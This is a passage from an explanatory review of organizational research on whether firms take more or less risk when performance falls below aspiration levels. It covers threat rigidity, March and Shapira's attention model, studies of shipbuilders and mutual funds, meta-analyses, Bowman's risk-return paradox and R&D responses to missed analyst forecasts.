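Vuori and Huy studied only Nokia, which they chose because it was an extreme case. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) ran a broader test in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*. They separated a threat's likely losses, the focus of prospect theory, from the loss of control it might bring, which is more the focus of threat-rigidity theory. A price war, for example, mainly threatens a firm with losses, while a new law that takes decisions away from managers mainly reduces their control, even if it costs the firm the same amount.

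They found that threats had the effects earlier research had predicted, both directly and in combination with characteristics of the organization. Opportunities did not have the predicted effects. This suggests that prospect theory and threat-rigidity theory could each be right about different features of a threat. George et al. (2006) later combined the two theories to explain how decision makers respond to threats to their organization's legitimacy.

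Most studies have not measured threats this carefully. Vuori and Huy point out that earlier tests relied on indirect signs of a threat, such as return on assets or a change in a firm's sources of funding, and did not record how different groups perceived the threat or what those groups then did. They concluded that the mechanisms in the 1981 theory remained largely speculative.

A fall in risk-taking after a shortfall has several possible causes. Suppose a shipbuilder earns 4%, misses its target and cancels an expansion. Its managers may have panicked and returned to old habits, or chosen security in the way Lopes described, or the bank may have refused to lend them the money. All three would produce the same positive slope below the aspiration level. To show that threat rigidity was responsible, a researcher would need evidence that the managers felt threatened, and that they used less information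 or centralized control before falling back on a familiar response.

More recent research has not solved the problem. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that the theory had become popular in many fields, but that researchers had not kept to its assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They recommend that future studies specify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and follow the effects over time and across individuals, groups and organizations.

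## What decides whether a firm gambles or freezes?

The organizational scholars James March and Zur Shapira proposed that a firm's response to a shortfall depends on what its managers focus on. Managers who focus on the aspiration level see a gap to close and take more risk as it widens, while those who focus on the survival point see a danger to avoid and take less risk as the firm nears it. Theories that predict gambling and theories that predict caution could therefore both be right, about different firms or about the same firm at different times.

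### Where managers direct their attention

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) draws on studies of executives to argue that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability, that their decisions depend heavily on which performance target they are focusing on, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. In standard decision theory, by contrast, a person compares risky options by their average outcome and by how widely the outcomes vary. On March and Shapira's account, a manager who is worried about bankruptcy might reject a plan with a 1% chance of ruining the firm as firmly as one with a 10% chance. If the same manager is thinking about a missed target, they may hardly consider the chance of ruin.

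In 1992, March and Shapira turned this idea into a mathematical model, in which the amount of risk a decision maker takes depends on the distance between current resources and a reference point. A decision maker who always focuses on the survival point takes less risk as resources shrink, while one who always focuses on the aspiration level takes more. If attention shifts from the aspiration level to the survival point as the shortfall grows, risk-taking rises at first and then falls.

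The model needs a rule for which point gets the attention. Audia and Greve proposed that managers focus on the closer one, and that a firm with more resources has a lower survival point because it can endure more bad years. Under this rule, attention switches halfway between the two points:

switching level = (aspiration level + survival point) / 2

Suppose two firms each aim for a 10% return and earn 4%. One has heavy debts and would fail if its return dropped to 2%. The other has plenty of cash and could survive a return of −20%. (This is a simplification, since real firms usually fail when they run out of money, not at a particular return.) The indebted firm's switching level is 6%, so at 4% its managers are focused on survival and cut investment. The cash-rich firm's switching level is −5%, so its managers are still focused on the target and gamble. If its results kept getting worse,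 it would take more and more risk until its return reached −5%, and then start taking less.

A study that pooled these two firms might find no relationship between shortfalls and risk. This could explain why earlier results were so contradictory, but the model is also hard to refute, because a researcher who sees a firm take more risk can always say that its managers were watching the aspiration level. A fair test needs a way to tell in advance which point managers will watch.

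Experimenters can control the danger directly. Audia and Greve cite an experiment and a survey in which very low performance made individuals less willing to take risks. In the experiment, 71% of managers sought risk when their returns were below target and no possible loss could ruin them. When the experimenters made ruinous losses possible for 75 managers, 64% switched to avoiding risk. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) reports four randomized studies of where people focus. In the first, people who focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than above it.

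### Small and large shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested the model on 11 Japanese shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995, with complete data for 178 firm-years. They could not observe managers' attention or the survival points, so they compared firms by number of employees. They predicted that small shipbuilders would take less risk as a shortfall grew and large ones would take more.

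Their most sensitive measure was the value of a shipbuilder's machinery, because firms can buy and install machines quickly. They put the logarithm of the number of employees on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest firm, Naikai, had 538 employees and a score of 0, and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104 and a score of 1. (Elsewhere the paper gives Naikai 589 employees.) For return on equity below the historical aspiration, they estimated:

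slope = 0.744 − 3.414 × size

A positive slope means that investment falls as the shortfall grows. The slope is 0.744 for the smallest firm and 0.744 − 3.414 = −2.670 for the largest, and both differ significantly from zero (p < 0.01). If each firm's return is 10 percentage points below its aspiration level, the coefficients imply that the smallest firm ends the year with machinery worth about 7% less than if it had met its aspiration, and the largest with machinery worth about 31% more. When Audia and Greve left out the interaction with size, the slope was 0.242 and not significantly different from zero, because the opposite responses of small and large firms partly canceled out.

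The slope for return on equity changes sign at a size of 0.744 / 3.414, or about 0.22, which is roughly 1,600 employees. Audia and Greve do not report a dividing line, so this figure is calculated from their published coefficients. The same calculation for return on assets gives about 1,550 employees. But for their broader index of factory expansion, which also covers buildings and workers, the slope for return on equity changes sign at about 6,600 employees. The data therefore support a difference between small and large shipbuilders much better than they support any particular threshold.

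The evidence that large firms take more risk is also weaker than the evidence that small firms take less. Using return on assets and the broader index, Audia and Greve found that small shipbuilders cut back, but the largest firm's response was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.18). Larger firms also expanded less in general, which Audia and Greve attributed to slow communication and the many approvals large organizations require. A large shipbuilder that invested more after a shortfall was therefore starting from a low level.

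Audia and Greve only partly ruled out the possibility that small firms couldn't pay for new machines. The difference between small and large firms remained after they controlled for cash flow from operations, which captures a firm's ability to invest without borrowing, but not whether a bank would have lent it money. They also found that expansion significantly increased small shipbuilders' debts and the share of their cash from sales that went to interest, but had no such effect on large shipbuilders. Managers of small firms thus had good reason to see expansion as dangerous, whether or not fear distorted their thinking.

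The main weakness is that 11 firms are very few for comparing small firms with large ones. Size was also closely correlated with diversification (0.77), so the large shipbuilders may have responded differently because they had other businesses to invest in or rely on. Audia and Greve controlled for diversification but did not test whether it changed the response to a shortfall, as size did. The sample leaves out 12 unlisted shipbuilders, two of which failed during the period. The pattern appeared only when firms fell short of their own past performance, and performance relative to other shipbuilders had no significant effect at any size.

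Research on 23,286 new Swedish firms found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. When performance fell short of the aspiration level, new and small firms reduced their organic growth (growth without acquisitions), while older and larger ones increased it. The Swedish evidence matters because even the smallest shipbuilder would count as a medium-sized or large firm in many industries. However, growing a new firm is less clearly risky than expanding a shipyard, because hiring one more consultant is easier to reverse.

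### Wanting to take a risk and being able to

A firm may cut investment because its managers have become cautious or because it has run out of money. *Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which Shapira coauthored, separates the risk managers want to take from the risk they are able to take. It proposes that as the shortfall grows, managers' motivation to take risks rises, levels off while some start to worry about survival, and then rises again. Meanwhile, poor results reduce the firm's ability to act. The paper therefore predicts that firms take the most risk at moderate shortfalls.

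Suppose a firm wants to spend $1 million on risky projects for every percentage point it falls short of its target. It can raise $12 million when it meets the target, but $2 million less for each point of shortfall. At 2 points, it wants to spend $2 million and could raise $8 million. At 4 points, it wants to spend $4 million and can raise exactly that. At 5 points, it wants to spend $5 million but can raise only $2 million. Its managers want to take more risk as the shortfall grows, but a researcher who saw only the spending would conclude that they became more cautious after 4 points.

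Ref and colleagues tested motivation in several experiments, the first with management students and three later ones with people who had management experience. In one of the later experiments, 200 participants each divided a firm's resources between a risky option and a safer use. Every firm had $300,000, but the aspiration level was $315,000, $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000, so the shortfall ranged from $15,000 to $500,000. The share participants put into the risky option rose with the shortfall (p < 0.001).

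The increases in risk-taking from one shortfall to the next were less clear. The p-value was 0.051 for the increase between shortfalls of $15,000 and $100,000, 0.18 between $100,000 and $300,000, and 0.035 between $300,000 and $500,000. Ref and colleagues interpret the last increase as a response to the approaching survival point. But every firm had $300,000 left, so none was closer to running out of money than the others. The experiment is good evidence that people take more risk when they are further from a target, but it cannot show what they do as failure approaches.

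Another experiment with 200 participants varied the size of the shortfall and the firm's remaining resources. Participants put 36% of those resources into the risky option when the shortfall was large and 24% when it was small (p < 0.001). The amount of resources had no effect on its own (p = 0.920). A larger shortfall seemed to increase risk-taking more in firms with more resources, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). The risky share rose from 22% to 37% in firms with $900,000 and from 26% to 34% in firms with $180,000.

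This agrees only partly with the shipbuilding results. Having fewer resources weakened the response to a shortfall, but participants with poor firms still took more risk as the shortfall grew, while small shipbuilders took less. One possible reason is that the participants could always afford the risky option, whereas a small shipbuilder might have wanted to expand and been unable to. Another is that the participants had no real company to lose.

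Ref and colleagues then used 3,926 observations of firms to see how shortfalls affected entry into new foreign markets, which is risky and expensive. In less concentrated industries, the estimated probability of entry rose from 6.2% for firms just below their aspiration level to 9.2% at a shortfall of 0.22 on the study's performance measure, then fell to 4.1% at 0.52. In more concentrated industries, where a few large firms have most of the sales, the probability peaked at 18.2%, at a shortfall of 0.52. The researchers had expected the peak in these industries to be higher and to come at a larger shortfall, because firms there tend to have higher profits and less competition, which makes losses easier to absorb. The peak was significantly higher (p = 0.036), but the evidence that it came at a larger shortfall was weaker (p = 0.074).

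The peak fits the theory, and *Entry into new foreign markets*, by Ref, Feldman and colleagues, had also found a mostly inverted-U relationship between shortfalls and entry. However, the two papers share some authors and examine the same kind of decision, so this is not much of an independent check.

Data on market entry also can't show whether motivation or ability produced the decline. *Motivation and Ability?*, a similarly titled paper on how established firms develop radical inventions, proposes that motivation is strongest when performance is moderately below the aspiration level and weakens when it falls much further. Both papers predict the same peak, but they imply different outcomes if an investor gives more money to a firm far below its target. The firm will probably gamble with the money if only its ability has declined, but it may just save it if its motivation has declined too.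 The experiments support the view that average motivation keeps rising or levels off as performance falls further, at least among people making decisions about imaginary firms.

### Buying businesses and selling them

A firm that cannot afford a bold investment can still make large changes, because some of them bring in money. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017), in *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?*, compared acquisitions, which use up resources, with divestments, which free them. They studied 530 large US companies in information and communications technology from 1992 to 2014.

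The internet company Verisign, for example, had been buying other companies regularly. In early 2008 it fell well short of its expected profitability, and its results worsened during the year. It almost stopped making acquisitions and sold several businesses in 2008 and 2009.

Across the whole sample, the further a firm's return on assets fell below its aspiration level, the fewer acquisitions and the more divestments it made. Firms with a shortfall one standard deviation larger made about 15% fewer acquisitions when the shortfall was measured against their own past and 14% fewer when it was measured against their peers. They made about 5% more divestments on both measures.

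Slack weakened these responses. Kuusela and colleagues measured it by the ratio of equity to debt, assuming that a firm with little debt can borrow if it needs to. The same increase in the shortfall reduced acquisitions by about 22% among firms with little slack, but by only 10 to 12% among firms with a lot. When firms fell short of their peers, those with little slack made about 12% more divestments and those with a lot made about 3% more. The evidence that slack affected divestments was much weaker when firms fell short of their own past performance (p = 0.164).

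Even companies with slack, in the form of low debt, still made fewer acquisitions as they fell further behind, while the largest shipbuilders invested more in machinery. An acquisition can cost billions of dollars, so perhaps even a firm with good credit hesitates to make one after a very bad year. Or shipbuilding may have been unusual.

Kuusela and colleagues attribute their results to a lack of resources, without assuming that managers became frightened or sought security. Their main results held after they controlled for bankruptcy risk and a separate measure of risk-taking. But they observed only announced deals, not those that managers considered and rejected, so a company that made no acquisitions may still have wanted to make one.

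Their results also show that peers can matter. They compared each company with the five firms in its industry that were closest to it in revenue and assets, and this produced stronger effects than using an industry average. The shipbuilders may therefore have seemed uninterested in their rivals partly because Audia and Greve compared each one with the average of all the others.

### Close to the survival point

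The evidence is least consistent for firms close to failure, where March and Shapira's model makes its most distinctive prediction. As Audia and Greve note, Miller and Chen (2004) found that poor performance increased risk-taking among the 10% of firms with the worst bankruptcy scores. Wiseman and Bromiley (1996) found the opposite among firms whose sales had fallen in at least four of seven years.

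The third experiment with experienced managers in *Motivation and Ability* suggests a reason for the disagreement. Each of its 289 participants made decisions about five firms, with shortfalls of $50,000, $150,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $585,000. On average, the share they put into the risky option rose between the first three levels (p < 0.001 for each step) and did not change significantly over the last two steps. The predicted second rise close to failure did not appear in the average.

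The average concealed very different responses by individuals. Leaving aside the largest shortfall, Ref and colleagues found four main patterns:

| Response as the shortfall grew | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Risk rose, then fell | 33% |
| Risk kept rising | 19% |
| Risk fell, then rose | 15% |
| Risk kept falling | 8% |

The remaining quarter or so fitted none of these patterns. The most common response was the one March and Shapira's model predicts when attention shifts from the aspiration level to the survival point. Only 8% behaved as if they had focused on the survival point throughout.

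At the largest shortfall, which left firms close to failure, about 45% of participants took more risk and 41% took less, while the rest stayed about the same (calculated from the published percentages for all four groups). Among those whose risk-taking had risen and then fallen, 54% took more risk again and 35% took even less. A real firm's response could therefore depend on who runs it. Participants with a stronger "prevention focus", a tendency to concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes, put 32% of resources into the risky option, compared with 38% for the others (p = 0.047), and their risk-taking rose less as the shortfall grew.

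These results are only indirect evidence about attention, because Ref and colleagues inferred what participants were focusing on from the risks they took. They treated lower risk-taking as a sign that a participant was focusing on the survival point, but that participant might have been thinking about something else.

Small firms in danger may try to grow rather than retreat. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, followed 14,760 new Swedish professional-services firms for up to eight years. Most began with fewer than two employees. When a venture's survival was in danger, its owners were more likely to try to grow than to close it, especially if the venture was older. Owners of larger ventures were less likely to close them, but also less likely to seek growth.

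Larger and older ventures were more inclined to grow when they were below their aspiration level, as in the research on 23,286 firms. When survival was in danger, the larger ones were less inclined to grow. Wennberg and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the complexity of decisions in a larger firm. The kind of business may also matter. Closing is a fairly safe choice for a consultant who works alone and can take a job elsewhere, so carrying on could be the riskier option. A shipbuilder's managers cannot protect the firm by closing it.

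### How a fear of failure can trap a firm

Managers who refuse to risk a bad year may protect the firm for now but make later recovery harder. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) examines this with a simulation in which firms look for better strategies by changing one thing at a time.

Suppose a phone maker with a physical keyboard and its own small set of apps earns 6. It would earn 3 if it only switched to a touch screen, 4 if it only opened its phones to outside app developers, and 9 if it did both, because each change makes the other more valuable. The firm aims for 8, so it isn't satisfied with 6. If its managers refuse to let earnings drop below 5, they will reject either change on its own and stay at 6. If they can tolerate earnings as low as 2, they can accept a temporary drop and then make the second change.

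Zeijen and colleagues see something like this in Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. After the iPhone and Android phones appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store. But it refused to give up its keyboard, expecting the change to hurt its performance too much, and it never recovered.

In their model, a strategy consists of many yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice can depend on several others. Each agent has an aspiration level and a survival point, both defined by its rank among the other agents. For example, an agent might aim for the top 10% and refuse any change that would put it in the bottom 5%. The survival point is a floor that managers set for themselves, so a firm could fall below it without failing. In each period, an agent below its aspiration level looks at every strategy that differs from its own in one choice. It picks at random among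 those that reach its aspiration level. If there are none, it picks at random among those above its survival point, and if there are none of those either, it keeps its current strategy.

Zeijen and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulations. When all agents had the same reference points, the aspiration level mattered more in the short run, but only the survival point affected performance in the long run. The populations that eventually did best had very low survival points and an aspiration level above roughly the 40th percentile. A higher aspiration level brought no long-run advantage, because an agent with a modest target still had to keep searching as the others improved.

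The result changed when agents with different reference points competed and the worst performers risked elimination. Agents that aimed for the top quarter and refused to drop into the bottom quarter then did best. A firm that tolerates very poor results can get through them to a better strategy, but in a competitive industry it may be eliminated first. The simulation leaves out the cost of changing strategy and gives its agents exact information about how each neighboring strategy would perform, so real firms face a harder problem.

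### Conditions that favor each response

A loss that takes a firm further below its aspiration level usually also brings it closer to its survival point. How close it comes depends on its slack.

Firms are most likely to take bold, expensive action when their shortfall is moderate and failure is still remote, because they have both a reason to take a risk and the money to pay for it. Firms with a large shortfall and little slack are more likely to cut investment or sell businesses. These predictions have the best support, and they hold whether managers fear failure or have run out of money.

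The evidence is mixed on firms with a large shortfall and plenty of slack. March and Shapira's model predicts that they will gamble, and the large shipbuilders partly fit this prediction, but the technology companies became more reluctant to make acquisitions even when they had little debt. Firms on the edge of failure are even harder to predict. They may become cautious, or gamble if their managers think caution will fail anyway.

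Size is the least reliable of the four conditions, because a large firm does not always have much slack. Debt, cash reserves and how long the firm could keep operating at its current rate of loss are better guides.

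## How well does the evidence hold up across many studies?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average and examines why the results differ. Meta-analyses of performance feedback generally find that firms respond more strongly as they fall further below their aspiration level, but the average effect is small. Most of the responses these studies cover also do not measure risk directly.

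### The average response

*Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a meta-analysis of 113 studies by Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, argues that researchers can largely reconcile the conflicting results by considering the kind of feedback a firm receives, the action it takes and the conditions it faces. *Unfinished business* reached similar overall results with a larger sample of 205 studies and about 3.4 million firm-years. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and the firm's response was −0.076. As with the slopes discussed earlier, the negative sign means that the response grows with the shortfall. Above the aspiration level, the average correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.237).

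A correlation of −0.076 is very weak. Its square is about 0.006, so the size of the shortfall accounts for roughly 0.6% of the variation in how firms respond. If shortfalls and responses both follow a normal distribution, the firm with the larger shortfall will have the stronger response in about 52% of randomly chosen pairs of firms below their aspiration levels, compared with 50% by chance.

The strength of the response also depends on what researchers measure. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 effects from 156 studies. The average effect ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the type of aspiration level, whether the study measured search or actual change, and the firm's age, ownership and industry. Even the strongest average effect explains only about 1% of the variation.

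*Performance feedback and firms' strategic actions* (Xue, Chen and Wu, 2023) combined 101 studies from more than 18 countries and reported a generally positive relationship between performance feedback and strategic action, both above and below the aspiration level. This seems to mean that firms act more the further they are from that level in either direction, whereas *Unfinished business* found an average relationship of about zero above it. The relationships in the 2023 paper were much stronger in countries where managers have more discretion. All these meta-analyses draw on much the same literature, so where they agree, they provide little independent confirmation.

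*Unfinished business* also averages raw correlations, which ignore other differences between firms. In the mutual fund data of Kacperczyk and colleagues, for example, the raw correlation between a fund's standing inside its company and its later change in total risk is slightly positive, at 0.020. After they controlled for the month, the type of fund and other factors, the relationship was clearly negative. A meta-analysis that used the raw figure would record the opposite of the study's conclusion.

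### Similar firms and industry leaders

Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, in *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, asked whether the response depends on whom a firm compares itself with. They combined 99 studies of social aspirations and found an average correlation of −0.084 below the aspiration level. However, they estimated that the true correlation varies between settings from about −0.34 to 0.17. They attributed 99% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that in about a quarter of settings, firms respond less as the shortfall grows, as threat-rigidity theory predicts.

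They then sorted the results by comparison group. The number of correlations behind each average is in parentheses:

| Comparison group | Below the aspiration level | Above the aspiration level |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | −0.087 (53) | 0.014 (49) |
| Similar firms or direct rivals | −0.098 (20) | −0.046 (14) |
| Top performers | −0.001 (7) | 0.104 (3) |

Firms responded more as they fell further behind similar firms, but on average they did not respond to how far they trailed the top performers. Blettner and colleagues suggest that a firm may lack the resources to copy the leaders, and may lose interest in them if they are too far ahead. Trailing the leaders may also not seem urgent, because almost every firm does.

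Above the aspiration level, firms that beat similar firms seemed to relax, while those that beat the top performers did more. Blettner and colleagues give the example of the German publisher Axel Springer, which already earned more from digital media than other European newspaper and magazine publishers. It could learn little from them, so its chief executive spent time in Silicon Valley studying companies such as Google and Facebook.

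The results for top performers are uncertain because they rest on few correlations. Below the aspiration level, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.10, so the true average correlation could be as strong as the one for similar firms. Blettner and colleagues also count the result of 0.104 as support for their hypothesis, although its p-value was 0.056.

A more basic problem is that researchers usually chose the comparison group themselves. A correlation near zero could mean that firms don't care about trailing the leader, or that few of the firms studied were trying to catch up. The average is therefore weak evidence about a firm whose managers aim to be first.

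Blettner and colleagues also had too few studies to calculate a separate average for risk-taking. They could only distinguish strategic change from all other responses, and found similar patterns for both when firms compared themselves with their industry or similar firms.

### What counts as risk

Studies of risk-taking can disagree because they measure different things. Some use the variance of a firm's returns, some use research spending and others use a single decision, such as an acquisition. Suppose a drug company misses its target and replaces ten small research projects, costing $10 million in total, with one long shot costing $6 million. Its research spending falls by 40%, which looks like less risk-taking, but its returns become much harder to predict, which looks like more. A study that counted acquisitions would show no response.

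Variance has a weakness of its own, because researchers usually calculate it from results that depend partly on luck. A firm's returns can swing because its managers gambled or because its largest customer went bankrupt. In a selective list of earlier work, Kacperczyk and colleagues classified 15 studies as measuring change, nine as measuring risk and only three as measuring risky change. (Two of the studies appear in more than one group.)

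In their mutual fund data, every correlation between the three measures of risk and the three measures of change was between −0.007 and 0.003. A researcher who knew how much a manager had traded or changed the fund's fees could therefore infer practically nothing about whether the fund had become riskier.

Kacperczyk and colleagues found that fund managers took more risk when they trailed funds in their own company and made more changes when they trailed funds elsewhere. Their main analysis fitted one slope across the whole range of performance, but they also tried separate slopes above and below the average. When a fund was below its own company's average, its risk rose with the shortfall on all three measures. Above the average, risk did not rise with performance, and on two measures it fell. The results for change were less consistent.

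To address the possibility that managers who like risk simply end up in funds that do badly, Kacperczyk and colleagues used 206 mergers between fund companies. A merger gives a manager new colleagues to be compared with, so it can change the fund's standing within the company even if the manager's attitude to risk stays the same. On average, funds in the merged companies rose in internal standing, and their risk fell on all three measures compared with funds in companies that did not merge. The three measures of change showed no significant effect.

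This is better evidence of cause and effect than the original correlation, but a merger also brings new bosses and new rules, which might make managers more careful. Fund managers can also estimate a stock's risk before they buy it. Kacperczyk and colleagues accept that their findings may apply less well where managers can't estimate risk in advance, such as when a firm enters an unfamiliar market.

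*Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking* (Zhou, Hahn and Lehman, 2022) identified two further sources of disagreement. Researchers differ in whether they study how likely people are to take a risk or how much they stake, and in whether they compare the aspiration level with current performance or with accumulated wealth.

Suppose a poker player has lost the last three hands but is still $500 ahead for the evening, and she starts to play more hands but bet less on each. Two researchers who judge her by her current performance could disagree about how she responded to the shortfall. One who counts the hands she plays could conclude that it made her bolder, and one who measures the size of her bets could conclude that it made her more cautious. A third researcher, who judges her by her accumulated wealth, could conclude that she had no shortfall.

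Zhou and colleagues used data from Texas Hold 'Em poker games and found that conclusions about how performance affects risky choices depended on these definitions. In their simulations, the definitions also led to inconsistent results for long-term performance and survival. A firm that has a bad year but still holds a large cash reserve is in a similar position to the poker player, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it has fallen short.

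### Bowman's paradox

Investors normally expect a higher return for accepting more risk. But Bowman (1980), in *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, found that within industries, companies with higher returns tended to have lower risk, which he measured by the variance of their accounting returns over time. This became known as Bowman's paradox.

According to the behavioral theory of the firm and prospect theory, firms with low returns have more variable returns because they fall below their aspiration levels and start to gamble. But other explanations involve no gambling. Good managers may earn high returns and also keep them steady. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* proposes vulnerability as an explanation. For instance, a weak firm might suffer more than a strong one in the same recession, so its returns would swing more even if its managers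 avoided risk. *Business Risk and Return* argues that industry conditions and business strategies are likely to affect both risk and return.

Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1985), in *An Examination of the Structural Stability of Bowman's Risk Return Paradox*, also found that the pattern was not stable across periods or industries and might disappear if researchers measured risk with stock market data. *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy* goes further, arguing that nobody can verify a claim about risk and return if it rests only on the mean and variance of the same returns.

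### Skewed returns can produce the pattern by arithmetic

*The Risk-Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (Henkel) showed that a considerable part of the pattern can be spurious when returns are skewed, meaning that large surprises are more common in one direction than in the other. Many firms have mostly ordinary years and an occasional terrible one, which lowers a firm's average return and raises the variance of its returns.

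Suppose 1,000 identical firms each have an 80% chance of earning 10% in any year and a 20% chance of losing 10%. Nothing they do changes these odds. After five years, a researcher calculates the average and variance of each firm's returns:

| Bad years | Firms (expected) | Average return | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 410 | 6% | 80 |
| 2 | 205 | 2% | 120 |
| 3 | 51 | −2% | 120 |

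All 1,000 firms face the same risk, but some are unlucky, and about seven will have four or five bad years. The correlation between average return and variance is about −0.9, so the firms with low returns look much riskier than the others.

A general formula lies behind this example. If a firm's yearly returns are independent and the odds stay the same, then:

covariance of average return and variance = μ₃ / n

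The covariance has the same sign as the correlation, and n is the number of years. μ₃ is the average cubed difference between each possible return and the expected return, weighted by probability. In the example, the expected return is 6%, so μ₃ = 0.8 × 4³ + 0.2 × (−16)³ = −768, and the covariance is −768 / 5 = −153.6. If the rare returns were unusually high instead of unusually low, μ₃ would be positive and the firms with the highest average returns would look riskiest.

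Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring performance in one period and risk in a later one. If the odds stay the same and the years are independent, one bad year doesn't help predict how much returns will vary afterwards. Henkel's title also refers to separating true effects from spurious ones, and a considerable spurious effect doesn't rule out a real one. But because of the spurious effect, Bowman's original comparison can't show how much of the pattern comes from managers' choices.

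### Learning can produce it without a change in attitude

A second objection is that risk-taking may be a by-product of adaptation, and that managers need not have become more willing to gamble. Measuring risk later does not answer this objection. Denrell (2008) reached this conclusion in *Organizational risk taking*, using a model in which organizations avoid activities that have gone badly for them. This avoidance alone reproduced a U-shaped pattern that researchers had observed, in which firms with very low and very high returns have more risk than those in the middle.

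A simplified example, not Denrell's own model, shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 firms are in a safe business that always earns 5%, and another 100 are in a risky business that earns 15% half the time and loses 5% half the time. Both businesses earn 5% on average. A firm that loses money picks a business at random for the next year, and all the others stay where they are. With typical luck, the second year looks like this:

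| Return in the first year | Firms | In the risky business in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 50 | 50% |
| 5% | 100 | 0% |
| 15% | 50 | 100% |

All 50 of the firms that lost money were already in the risky business, and half of them left it. As a group, they responded to the loss by taking less risk. But a researcher who compares them with the firms that earned 5% will find that poor performance predicts more risk a year later, and may wrongly conclude that the losses made managers gamble.

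Sakhartov and Folta's simulation raised a similar doubt about radio stations. Denrell's model also made new predictions that were consistent with the data, so the argument does more than show what could happen.

The best reply is to follow the same firm over time. In the example, this would show that the losing firms had reduced their risk. Kacperczyk and colleagues studied changes in each fund's risk, and their results generally held when they controlled for permanent differences between funds. The underperforming managers had therefore made their own funds riskier, which is hard to explain if they were only abandoning what had failed.

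Experiments avoid both objections, since the researcher decides who falls short. Participants in Ref and colleagues' experiments had no past returns that could be skewed and no earlier activities to abandon. They still put more money into the risky option when the shortfall was larger. The firms were imaginary, but these results are stronger evidence than Bowman's paradox that a shortfall can make people more willing to take risks.

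### Managers can choose an easier comparison

Some firms may show no response because their managers don't accept that they have fallen short. Jordan and Audia developed this idea in 2012, using the psychological concept of self-enhancement, the desire to see oneself in a favorable light. As Blettner and colleagues describe it, poor results threaten managers' self-image, and managers may protect it by comparing their firm with one that is doing worse. This comparison makes them less likely to learn from their mistakes.

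Managers who find a flattering comparison for their firm don't look for a solution because they see no problem. They may feel no stress, but in a researcher's data they look the same as managers who froze under stress.

Managers can also choose a different measure of success. If profits are down but sales are up, they can start to talk about growth.

The average response might be so weak partly because some firms explain their shortfalls away. If half of all firms do this and the other half respond, the average slope will be half as steep as it is among the firms that respond. A small average effect would then not show that managers are indifferent to results they accept as bad.

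Experienced managers may be more likely to explain away a shortfall. *Unfinished business* found an average correlation of −0.059 below the aspiration level in studies that included the chief executive's tenure or experience, and −0.110 in studies that did not. It attributes the weaker response to overconfidence, which managers develop as they come to trust lessons from a few past decisions. The pattern reversed for expertise from education or specialization, with an average correlation of −0.166 in studies that included it and −0.078 in studies that did not.

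However, these comparisons are weak evidence because they are between studies that included a variable and studies that did not. A study that records how long chief executives have been in their jobs is not necessarily a study of firms with long-serving chief executives. *Unfinished business* also cites two tests that are more direct. Gaba and colleagues (2022) found that career experience made decision makers worse at recognizing and responding to poor performance. Blagoeva and colleagues (2020) expected experience to make them more responsive and found the opposite.

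Managers can't always choose whom to compare themselves with. In the mutual fund companies, superiors made the internal comparison for them, which may be one reason fund managers responded to it so clearly. Kacperczyk and colleagues expect the effect to be less clear in companies where people disagree about how to measure performance and each unit argues for the measure that makes it look best.

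## Does the extra risk go into research, rule-breaking or safety?

Meta-analyses average actions with very different consequences. A firm that wants to close a shortfall can start an ambitious research project, pay a bribe or put off repairs to a machine. The research costs money now and may take five to ten years to pay off. The bribe could win a contract this quarter, and putting off the repairs saves money immediately. If managers mainly want to get back to the target quickly, research should be the least attractive of the three.

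### Research spending

Studies disagree about whether firms spend more on research when they fall below their aspiration levels. In some, firms raised their R&D intensity (research and development spending as a percentage of sales) when they fell below those levels and lowered it when they exceeded them. *The Impacts of Performance Relative to Analyst Forecasts and Analyst Coverage* (Gentry and Shen, 2013) cites this earlier work, including a 2007 study by Chen and Miller.

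Gentry and Shen studied a different target, the earnings per share that stock analysts forecast. A chief executive who misses the forecast may see the share price drop and may lose their job, and cutting R&D raises profit immediately. The data covered 14,729 firm-years from 2,539 US manufacturers between 1979 and 2005. Gentry and Shen measured the gap between actual and forecast earnings as a fraction of the forecast. Among firms that missed the forecast, the slope was −0.31, so those with the largest misses cut R&D the most.

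The effect is modest. A firm that earns $1 per share against a forecast of $2 has a gap of 0.5, which implies an R&D intensity about 0.16 percentage points lower the next year. The average R&D intensity was 5.6%. Firms that beat their forecasts also cut R&D as the gap grew, but about half as steeply. Gentry and Shen had predicted this because analysts tend to raise their forecasts after a good year, which makes the next target harder to reach.

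They suggest that their results differ from Chen and Miller's because analysts followed every firm in their sample, while many of Chen and Miller's firms had no analyst coverage. Their own results are mixed, though. Among firms that missed their forecasts, R&D intensity rose as profitability fell relative to the firm's own past, but dropped as profitability fell relative to the industry. A firm that has to satisfy investors within a year has little use for research that takes ten years to produce results, but a firm that measures itself against its own past may have more time.

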